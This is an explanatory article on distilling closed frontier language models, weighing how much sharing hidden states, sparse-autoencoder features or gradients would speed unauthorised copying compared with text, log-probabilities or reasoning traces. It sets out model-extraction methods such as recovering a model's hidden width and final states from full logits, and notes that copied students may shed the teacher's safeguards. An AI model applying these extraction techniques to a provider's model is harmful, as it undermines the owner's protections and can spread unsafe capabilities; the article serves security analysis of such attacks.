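# Copying frontier AI models through their hidden states and internal features

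## Distillation, and what an outsider can see of a closed model

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to make cheaper models. They train a very large model, train a smaller one on its outputs, and sell the smaller one for everyday work. Anthropic called this a widely used and legitimate method in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post it wrote mainly to accuse three laboratories of distilling its own model, Claude, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation without the owner's permission is called adversarial distillation.

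The most capable models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. The companies keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, on their servers, and customers send text in and get text back. A company could also show customers the many intermediate numbers its model computes to produce each word. How much faster could someone copy the model's abilities with those numbers than with the answers alone?

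### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To choose the next token it first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share.

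Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the modern form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They pointed out that a trained classifier also gives some probability to every wrong answer, and that the relative sizes of these small probabilities hold much of what the classifier has learned. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The plain label "BMW" doesn't include this information.

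A toy case shows what the student gains. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "She poured the tea into the". Suppose the teacher and a half-trained student produce these numbers:

| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 0.876 | 0.690 | 4 | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| pot | 3 | 0.118 | 0.254 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.154 |
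| car | 0 | 0.006 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.154 |

If the next word in the training text is "cup", ordinary training considers only the probability the student gives to "cup". The student gives it 0.909 and the teacher gives it 0.876, so the student does better by this measure. But the student gives "pot" and "car" the same probability, even though "pot" is a more plausible next word in a sentence about tea.

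Distillation measures the gap between the whole distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

At T = 2 this comes to about 0.07, nearly all of it from "pot" and "car". (Hinton and colleagues actually wrote their loss as a cross-entropy. It differs from the KL divergence only by the teacher's own entropy, which nothing in the student can change, so the two train the student identically.)

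The derivative of this loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which here gives +0.001 for "cup", −0.050 for "pot" and +0.049 for "car". Training moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises "pot", lowers "car" by about as much and barely changes "cup". Training on the correct word would instead have raised "cup" and lowered "pot" and "car" equally.

In practice trainers often use both losses. Hinton and colleagues added them, with a considerably lower weight on the label term, and multiplied the teacher term by T² because its derivatives shrink roughly as 1/T². *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) also adds a label term and a teacher term. At very high temperatures, the derivative of the unscaled teacher term with respect to the student's logit zᵢ tends to (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit, N is the number of classes and both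 sets of logits have a mean of zero, so the student learns to match the teacher's logits. "Logit distillation" has become the usual name for any training on output probabilities with no internal signal.

The early results were striking, though on small problems. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large "teacher" network made 67 test errors. A smaller "student" network made 146 when they trained it normally and 74 when they also trained it to match the teacher's soft outputs at a temperature of 20. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected its bias against that class. They tuned the correction on the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, nearly everything the student had learned about 3s must have come from the small probabilities that the teacher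 gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Hinton and colleagues concluded from results like this that soft targets carry more information per training example than labels do, so a student can often be trained on much less data. The security question starts from this point. Their results also suggest that a very small student can't use all of that information. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, apparently because a student that small did better when it ignored the teacher's very negative logits.

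### Where the other signals sit

A language model computes its logits last. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first turn each input token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, each with two steps. The attention step mixes information between positions. For every position, it computes attention weights over that position and the ones before it, which are positive and sum to one, and adds in a mixture of those positions' contents in those proportions. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately.

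A hidden state, or activation, is the vector a layer outputs for a given token. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per vector (round figures, for illustration) computes 480,000 hidden-state numbers for every token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by a large matrix W to get the logits, z = Wh. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 8,000 numbers, the 100,000 logits have only 8,000 degrees of freedom. Someone who collected complete logit vectors for enough prompts could therefore work out the width of the model and reconstruct the final hidden states up to an unknown change of coordinates. So complete logits and the last hidden state hold very nearly the same information about the teacher. Any further benefit from the model's internals must come from the earlier layers or from the internals being easier to learn from.

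The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything to a person. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, therefore train a second, separate network on the hidden states, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It computes a long list of feature activations f from h and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and E, D, b and c are learned. Training penalises both the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and the number of features active at once, so each h is represented by a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands or even millions. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a kind of bug in code. Since f is computed from h, it can't contain more information about the teacher than h does, but it may be useful to a copier because that information is already separated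 into features.

### From text to gradients

The table lists what a model's owner could give an outsider, roughly from least to most informative. It also shows what the public could get from closed frontier models at the end of 2026.

| Signal | What the copier receives | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One chosen token per position | Yes, but without the full reasoning |
| Top-k log-probabilities | Logarithms of the probabilities of the k likeliest tokens | Some OpenAI models, k up to 20 |
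| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Open-weight models only |
| Embeddings | One vector for a whole text | Yes, from separate encoder models |
| Hidden states | One vector per token per layer | Open-weight models only |
| SAE features | A short list of active features per token, at the layers that have an SAE | Open-weight models only |
| Gradients | Derivatives of the model's outputs | Open-weight models only |

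The order is not strict. An embedding summarises a whole document in one vector, so it may well contain less information per token than the full logits. The term "gradients" also covers very different things. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input form a table called the Jacobian, which shows how the answer would shift under small input changes that the copier never submitted as queries. A gradient with respect to the weights is as large as the model. For a single token, its entry for each weight matrix is the product of the vector that went into that matrix and an error signal, so a copier who has this gradient can more or less read off the hidden states as well.

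Outsiders don't see all the text a closed model writes. The leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and the companies withhold most of it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, as of November 2026, customers pay for these reasoning tokens but cannot read them. At most they receive an encrypted block, which they can send back with the next request. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from the same month, lists final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools as what users normally see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full reasoning from users.

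Outsiders can apparently get log-probabilities from some OpenAI models but not others. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, sets a limit of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and warns that support for settings differs by model. Posters in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives crashed on some of these models. The original GPT-5 series rejected all log-probability requests. One answer in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces these rejections back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

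The calls shown in the forum posts had reasoning switched off, and the newest models in OpenAI's guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject any request to switch it off. If log-probabilities still depend on that setting, OpenAI's best models now return none. This is an inference from forum posts and a settings page, and a direct test would be more reliable. Other companies set their own rules, which can change with any release.

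Anyone can buy embeddings, but they come from encoder models that companies build for search and similar jobs, so they reveal little about what happens inside the flagship chat model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can get everything else in the table by computing its logits, hidden states and gradients on their own machines and training an SAE on it. No company with a closed frontier model appears to offer these to the public.

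Outsiders can't confidently draw up the same table for vetted researchers, because companies tend to settle their access in individual agreements and publish little of the terms. No company seems to have a standing offer of hidden states, features or gradients from a closed frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum describes training a student on the teacher's "inner activations" as a common technique of authorised distillation, which it defines as happening inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. It says adversarial distillers often have only the outputs.

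### Copying a skill, copying a function, recovering the weights

People use "stealing a model" for at least three different aims, and the value of internal access differs between them.

Most distillers want a student that matches the teacher at a capability such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, and they measure success by the student's score. They do not care whether the student gives the same answers as the teacher, and would welcome one that did better.

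Copying the exact function is more demanding, because the student also has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" for how closely the copy matches the original. A copy can be as capable as the original without having high fidelity, since two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may agree on as few as 80. Someone might want high fidelity to rehearse an attack on the copy before trying it on the original.

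An attacker who recovered the weights would have the model itself and would not need to train a copy. Outputs alone can never determine the weights completely, because reordering the units inside a layer gives different weights that compute the same function. In practice, the obstacle is the model's size. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though they note that attackers can recover some components.

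Capability copying is the aim that matters most for a company with a closed model, because it bypasses the defences the company has already paid for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights from thieves and insiders, but distillation needs no access to the weights. The student also might not inherit the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student could pick up the teacher's skill at cyberattacks and help with requests that the teacher would have refused.

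The security literature usually separates "black-box" attackers, who know nothing of a model's internal structure, from "white-box" attackers, who know all of it. Internal access, where an outside researcher can read a model's activations but never holds its weights, falls between the two. A company has to consider this kind of access when someone wants to study its model's inner workings without receiving a copy of the model.

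Whether a company can safely share hidden states depends on how much they reduce the teacher output needed to copy a skill, compared with the text or probabilities an outsider could get anyway. Suppose a company estimates that copying some skill from text would take ten billion tokens, and therefore feels safe giving a research group 100 million. If hidden states cut the requirement by a tenth, the company can add them to the grant with little worry, but if they cut it a hundredfold, the same grant is enough to copy the skill. The reduction has to be measured on a student that an outsider could build. This rules out a good deal of published evidence, because many of the people who trained students on hidden states were compressing their own models and could start the student from the teacher's weights.

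## How far copying from text alone goes

Anyone with an account can collect the text a closed model produces and train another model on it. How well this works and how much text copiers use are the baseline for judging copying from hidden states or features.

### Answers and written reasoning

In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the copier sends the teacher questions, stores the answers and trains the student to predict them one token at a time. The loss for each token y in an answer is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student gave it. A single answer contains very little information about the teacher's probabilities. In the tea example, the teacher will usually write "cup", and the student learns nothing about "pot". If the copier asked a thousand times, the teacher would write "pot" about 120 times and "car" about six times. With enough answers, the copier can estimate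 the whole distribution from text, but this takes far more queries than reading the probabilities directly.

Some copiers have worked with small data sets. Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. A set that small probably works, if it works at all, by redirecting abilities that the 72-billion-parameter model already has. Reuters cautions that distillation doesn't copy all of a leading model's capabilities.

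Reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes before its answer, give the student much more text per question than answers alone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to write about 800,000 worked solutions. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek filtered them for correctness and readability, then used them for supervised fine-tuning of open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Academic researchers often use far fewer traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) trains students on public sets of about 17,000 and 114,000. All of these projects may have used many more traces than they needed.

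*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) compares training on bare answers with training on answers and reasoning. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, sorted 500,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event. Training on both the reasoning and the label, with half the loss on each, used the data more efficiently than training on labels alone. But a label is only one to three tokens long, while the full set with reasoning came to about 2.6 billion training tokens, or some 5,200 per headline including the prompt. Reasoning was therefore more efficient per headline, but could easily have been less efficient per token. The students were also cut-down copies of the teacher, which an outsider could not build.

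Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested whether students can learn as well from shortened reasoning. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models compress them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Compression made training 2 to 7.6 times faster, but for both teachers, students trained on the full traces were more accurate at every scale. Students trained on compressed traces also wrote answers 3 to 19 times shorter, with smaller reductions for one of the teachers.

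The choice of teacher also matters, and the largest isn't always the best. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* compares students trained on verified outputs from different reasoning models. The student trained on traces from AM-Thinking-v1 consistently did best, scoring 84.3 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and 65.9 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to teach produced better students than pipelines that used reasoning from models orders of magnitude larger. Some of a trace's value therefore comes from how well it suits the student, and a copier may be able to get that part without the frontier model.

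### The teacher's judgement of the student's attempts

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text has a weakness. The student practises only on sentences the teacher wrote, but later has to continue its own, including ones with mistakes that the teacher would never have made. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post for the company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the reverse KL divergence as the loss:

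KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

This is the earlier formula with the student's distribution q and the teacher's p swapped, so the student's probabilities are now the weights. For each token the student writes, the gap is ln(q/p). In the tea example at T = 1, the gap is +2.04 if the student writes "car", −0.96 if it writes "pot" and +0.04 if it writes "cup". Training therefore sharply lowers the probability of "car" and raises that of "pot".

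On-policy distillation corrects the student at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a whole attempt a single score. The student seems to need much less practice as a result. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is given the reference solution and the student isn't. Across three Qwen3 models and several mathematics benchmarks, self-distillation matched or beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with substantially fewer sampled tokens. It is less clear whether the gain comes from giving the teacher the solution.

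*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* points out that a teacher similar to the student has little to teach it, while guidance from a very different teacher often doesn't help. In practice this mostly confines on-policy distillation to models of the same family, which limits its use for theft. A copier also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, but the log-probabilities outsiders can still get from some closed models are for those models' own replies.

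Outsiders can still ask a closed model to grade something. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the judging ability of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from their scores alone, using budgets of roughly 300 and 2,000 queries. The copies were up to 73.3% accurate at scoring single responses and up to 87.0% accurate at choosing the better of two. A copier could use one to grade a student's attempts without asking the teacher again, though these accuracies don't measure how well a student trained this way would perform.

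Copiers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. In *OPDSearch+*, Wang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, first by on-policy distillation from an off-the-shelf teacher and then by reinforcement learning. It beat earlier models of that size trained by reinforcement learning, by 13.1% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Wang's explanation is that distillation gives the student a starting point from which reinforcement learning finds a better solution than it could from scratch.

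### OpenAI's study of exact reasoning traces

OpenAI tested internally how much a company protects by hiding its model's reasoning, and described the study in its November 2026 post. The post also covers defences that OpenAI says cut the success rate of one kind of reasoning-extraction attack to 0.2%. Every training run in the study started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see, with summaries in place of the full reasoning, while in the comparison it learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

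The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI is concerned that a student trained on many harmless outputs like these may pick up skills that also work for attacks.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* and IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* report that, after supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Both qualify the result with "generally" or "usually", which implies there were exceptions.

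OpenAI then gave both students further reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that the student with the exact traces then stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested, meaning the most computation a student could use while answering. At smaller budgets, the student trained on visible material did better. Asianet Newsable says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", which is consistent with this account but omits the reversal. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The company has an interest in that conclusion, so its reporting of the reversal makes the result somewhat more believable.

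None of the three news reports gives a benchmark score or the size of the lead at any stage, so a reader can't tell whether the exact traces added one percentage point or twenty. The reports also omit the size of the student, the number of training examples, the amount of reinforcement learning and the inference budgets. They don't describe any runs with different amounts of teacher output, which a company would need to estimate how many fewer examples a copier with the traces would require.

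The reversal might be due to the token budget. Griot and colleagues' students wrote much longer answers after training on full traces, and a student that reasons at length may run out of budget before it finishes. With enough budget, the long reasoning helps. This is only a guess, since Griot and colleagues used different models and tasks.

Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught both students much of what one had already learned from the traces. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that researchers have conflicting results on whether distillation alone or reinforcement learning alone improves a model's reasoning more, which makes it hard to say where the value of stolen traces comes from. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is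 available for training. If one can substitute for the other, as OpenAI's result hints, then a richer signal helps most when the copier is short of computing power.

### Reasoning that the copier never saw

A copier who can't get a model's reasoning may not need it. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions during long tasks, without its reasoning. The students acted more like the teacher but kept reasoning in their own style. The table shows their success rates on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

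| Student | Teacher | What the student learned from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and short reasoning summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and reasoning summaries | 7% | 48% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model, and the summaries in the last row are the ones it returns to customers. The same training raised Qwen3-4B from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. With the open teacher, the small student gained 11 points from actions alone and another 17 when summaries were added. So a company that hides its model's full reasoning but publishes summaries may still be giving away a good part of the reasoning's value. These figures compare each student with its own starting point,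 so measuring how much hiding the reasoning protected would also require a student trained on the full reasoning.

Other researchers train a model to write the missing reasoning. Given a question and the teacher's final response, it produces reasoning that could have led to that response, and the student trains on that. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tests this partly on a model called MiMo, whose real traces aren't used to train the reconstruction model. It compares students trained on reconstructed reasoning with students trained on the real traces. It also warns that a more accurate student doesn't prove that the method recovered the original reasoning.

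Recovering a model's exact reasoning matters less to a copier than to a scientist. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the answers of Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model, and replaces the reasoning that accompanies them rather than trying to reconstruct it faithfully. It tests whether reasoning written in the style of the student's own model family can teach better than the teacher's original. The success of the small 7-billion-parameter teacher makes this plausible. If it holds for frontier models, hiding the reasoning traces would protect the company's exact text but not much of the model's skill.

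### Why a hidden state is a different case

OpenAI's study is the closest available test of a richer signal from a frontier company, because reasoning, like hidden states, is something the teacher computes and its owner withholds. The study is a good reason to distrust results measured straight after distillation. A gain from hidden states could shrink, or even reverse, once the copier adds reinforcement learning. It could also depend on how much computation the student may use when it answers.

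The comparison between reasoning text and hidden states is weaker in other respects. A student that trains on reasoning learns to write steps it can reuse on new problems, and any language model can train on text. A hidden state is in the teacher's own coordinates, and the student's vectors usually have a different width, so the copier needs something like a projector, a small learned map between the two, before the student can learn from the teacher's hidden states.

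Hidden states are also harder to replace than written reasoning. Another model can write a usable line of reasoning because many different ones can lead to the same answer. But a copier who needed the teacher's actual hidden states would have to get them from the owner, because text alone doesn't determine the coordinates the teacher uses.

Sharing hidden states might also weaken the protection of the reasoning itself, even if researchers can read only the states for the answer. Because of attention, those states depend partly on the withheld reasoning that came before the answer. OpenAI's comparison of traces with summaries doesn't test how much of the reasoning someone could recover from them.

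## Whether a richer signal means fewer samples

Hidden states speed up copying only if a student that trains on them needs less of some resource, such as computing power or teacher output, to reach the same score. Researchers who compress their own models mostly care about computing power and final quality, while a company with a closed model cares about how much teacher output a copier has to collect. A method can do well on the first two measures and badly on the third, or the reverse.

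### Four costs of copying

Take one student, one task and one target score. Let N_text be the number of teacher tokens the student needs to reach that score from text alone, and N_hidden the number it needs if it also gets hidden states. The gain in sample efficiency is

G = N_text / N_hidden

If G is 1, hidden states save nothing. In the earlier example, G was 100, so a research grant could cover the cost of copying a skill. G can depend on the target score, since hidden states might help a student reach a middling score quickly but not help it gain the last few points. It can also depend on the student.

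Teacher tokens should include both those a copier sends and those the teacher returns. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack's tokens this way, and separately measures how long the attack takes, because providers limit how fast customers can send requests. Counting the tokens sent matters here because the teacher computes hidden states for the prompt too. A copier could submit ordinary web pages and collect a vector for every token without asking the teacher to write anything.

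The owner can see and cap teacher tokens. A copier also has to consider student training tokens, compute and money. Training tokens outnumber teacher tokens when the student goes through the same stored data several times. For example, ten passes over 100 million teacher tokens make a billion training tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Money covers hardware, storage and queries, though a researcher with a grant may get the queries free.

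*A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) gives figures that show how these quantities differ. Its smaller student has about 100 million parameters in its layers, vectors of 640 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Ordinary training takes about six operations per token for each of those parameters, plus 6 × 640 × 32,000 for the output scores, or roughly 720 million operations per token. One of the paper's methods starts with a phase in which the student's middle layer learns to match the teacher's. This phase takes 0.442 times as many operations per token, because only half of the student's layers train and the student doesn't compute output scores. The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities, which takes about as many operations per token as ordinary training.

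Suppose two copiers each have enough compute for ten billion tokens of ordinary training. The first uses only logit distillation and needs ten billion teacher tokens. The second spends half its compute on the hidden-layer phase, which covers 11.3 billion tokens, and the rest on five billion tokens of ordinary training. It needs 16.3 billion teacher tokens if all the text is new, or 11.3 billion if it stores both signals and reuses the text. If the two students end up equally good, the hidden-layer method has used the same compute but more teacher tokens. Guigon and colleagues compare their methods at equal compute, which is sensible for a company that owns the teacher. They also treat the teacher's computation as negligible because they had stored its outputs beforehand, but an outsider pays for it with each query.

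The trade can also go the other way, since extra reinforcement learning may replace some of the teacher's output, as OpenAI's study hinted.

### The argument from bits

The argument for using hidden states is that they contain far more bits per token than text does, and that the extra bits describe steps of the computation, while the output gives only the result. A student model trained on those steps would then need fewer examples.

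A hidden state contains far more raw bits than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 8,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128,000 bits, which is thousands of times as many. The model computes one of these at every layer.

The number of raw bits is a poor guide to how much a student can learn, though. Much of a hidden state may repeat things the copier already knows, such as which token the model just read. Full logits for 100,000 tokens take up 1.6 million bits at the same precision, 12.5 times as many as the hidden state they come from, but contain no more information. Guigon and colleagues keep only the teacher's 128 largest logits at each position, and cite earlier work by Peng and colleagues in which the number kept made little difference. Most of the bits in the full logits therefore seem to be of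 little use to a student.

### Full logits and the last hidden state

Whether the extra bits describe steps of the computation depends on the layer. Those in the last hidden state, h, mostly don't, because the full logits, z = Wh, already determine h up to a change of coordinates.

A tiny example shows how. Suppose the hidden states have two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens and

W = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1; 1 −1]

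If h = (5, 3), the logits are (5, 3, 8, 2). For any other h, the third logit is still the sum of the first two and the fourth is still their difference. Someone who has seen complete logits for a few prompts can find these rules without seeing W, and can then calculate the last two logits from the first two.

Carlini and colleagues prove the general version. They put the logit vectors from many prompts side by side in a matrix Q, so that Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. If the hidden states have width h, the rank of Q is at most h, and it is exactly h with enough varied prompts. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, and found that after more than 2,048 prompts, further logit vectors added no new independent directions.

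From the same matrix, the attacker can recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates, as W̃ = WG for some invertible h × h matrix G. Solving W̃h̃ = z for a new prompt then gives h̃ = G⁻¹h, the teacher's last hidden state in the changed coordinates. This change hardly matters for copying, since a linear projector can learn to undo it. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from logits if the model is a transformer with the usual residual connections.

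Complete probabilities are as useful to an outsider as complete logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove that a model's probabilities also lie in a space with only as many dimensions as the hidden state. Once an outsider has that many independent outputs, every other output is a combination of them. They estimated that the hidden state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has 4,096 dimensions. For a model of that size with a vocabulary of 100,000, about 4% of each new output then determines the rest.

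A student that already trains on full logits might still learn faster from the last hidden state. The KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, while a squared error on the hidden state penalises a mistake in any direction. The gain would come from an easier training target, and training on the logits at a higher temperature might capture some of it.

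But outsiders don't get full logits. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned them in 2024, so they reconstructed the logits from the top few log-probabilities and a setting that let customers shift individual logits. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Some OpenAI models still return 20 log-probabilities, but a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. A company that gave researchers last hidden states would therefore give them much more than its customers get, and anyone who also knew W could compute the full logits.

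The earlier layers' states are different because the later layers transform them and discard part of them, and a copier without the weights can't reverse that process.

### Extra information during training

Hidden states are available while the student trains, but the finished student has to work without them. Statisticians call such help privileged information. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that learns to spot cancer in biopsy images. An oncologist's written report on each image could help with training, but no report will exist when the program sees a new image.

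Their theory explains why such help could matter a great deal. On hard problems, the standard bound on excess error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. On easy problems, where the learner can fit the training data perfectly, it shrinks like 1/n. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 0.001 may take a million examples at the first rate but only a thousand at the second.

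Lopez-Paz and colleagues then assume that a student learns from its teacher at a rate of 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. The student does better with the teacher than without it if α is above ½ and the teacher is simple and accurate enough. They believe α is generally above ½ because soft labels contain more information than hard ones. This assumes the argument from bits, so their inequality isn't independent support for it.

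Their simulations are more informative. Each student is a simple linear classifier that trains on 200 examples with 50 input numbers.

| Extra information | Student without it | Student after distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the decision boundary (labels noisy) | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Clean versions of noisy inputs | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The 3 inputs that matter, the same for every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
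| The 3 inputs that matter, different for every example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

Clean inputs didn't help significantly, because they carry no information about the noise the student will face later. The last row is more worrying for a copier, because the extra information made the teacher almost perfect but didn't help the student. The rule isn't linear in the student's own inputs, so a linear student can't express it. A small student could have the same problem with a hidden state from a much larger model.

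In these simulations, only the teacher trained on the extra information, and the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, so the results are closer to logit distillation than to matching hidden states. One of their image experiments is another case where a method needs less of one kind of data but more of another. With 300 labelled images, distillation on those images alone didn't help. It did help when the teacher also labelled the rest of a 50,000-image training set, so the student needed fewer human labels but many more teacher answers.

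*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) argues that the improvements in earlier studies may not come from the privileged information. In its experiments across many application areas, leading methods failed to transfer knowledge from that information.

### When internal access provably helps

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks how many examples it takes to turn one model into another kind of model. The distiller has the source model's weights, so the only unknown is the distribution of inputs the model will face. If the target class can match every source model to any desired accuracy, the distiller needs about log(1/δ)/ε sample inputs, where ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of failure. With both at 1%, that is about 460 inputs, ignoring constants, and the number doesn't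 grow with the size of the models.

The theorem is less alarming than it looks because it doesn't model theft. It assumes the distiller has the weights, and someone who has the weights doesn't need distillation to steal the model. The theorem bounds the number of inputs, but it allows the distiller to run the source model on any input as often as necessary, and it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

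A result about decision trees is closer to internal access. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs, and each path through it amounts to a statement such as "input 3 is on and input 7 is off". Boix-Adserà considers a neural network that has learned to behave like such a tree. He assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which in this case means that a fixed weighted sum of the network's activations gives the truth value of every such statement:

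w · φ(x) = g(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of all the network's activations on input x, g is the statement and w is a vector of limited length. The algorithm searches for statements that pass this test and uses them to write out the tree. When the inputs are uniformly random, its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, the running time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth. The best earlier method that used only the network's answers took more than polynomial time, even for uniform inputs.

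This theorem supports the idea that activations reveal the steps of a computation, because each path is a step in the tree's computation and the activations identify it. Someone who could read the activations for inputs of their choice, without the weights, could apparently run the algorithm. But the theorem compares running times. It doesn't give the factor by which activations reduce the number of queries, which is the figure a company would need.

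### Finding the relevant bits

The clearest example of needing fewer samples is a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the learner isn't told which ones. With d = 100 and k = 4, there are about 3.9 million possible choices. The puzzle is hard because a learner who has found three of the four relevant values still sees answers that look like coin flips.

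*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses students that learn this puzzle from random inputs. A student that trains only on a nearly perfect finished teacher's outputs needs on the order of d^(k−1) samples, which for d = 100 and k = 4 is 100³, or a million, ignoring constants. It needs far fewer if it also trains on outputs from partway through the teacher's training. Those outputs correlate slightly with each relevant value separately, and the correlation fades as the teacher improves. Outsiders rarely have such intermediate versions of a closed model.

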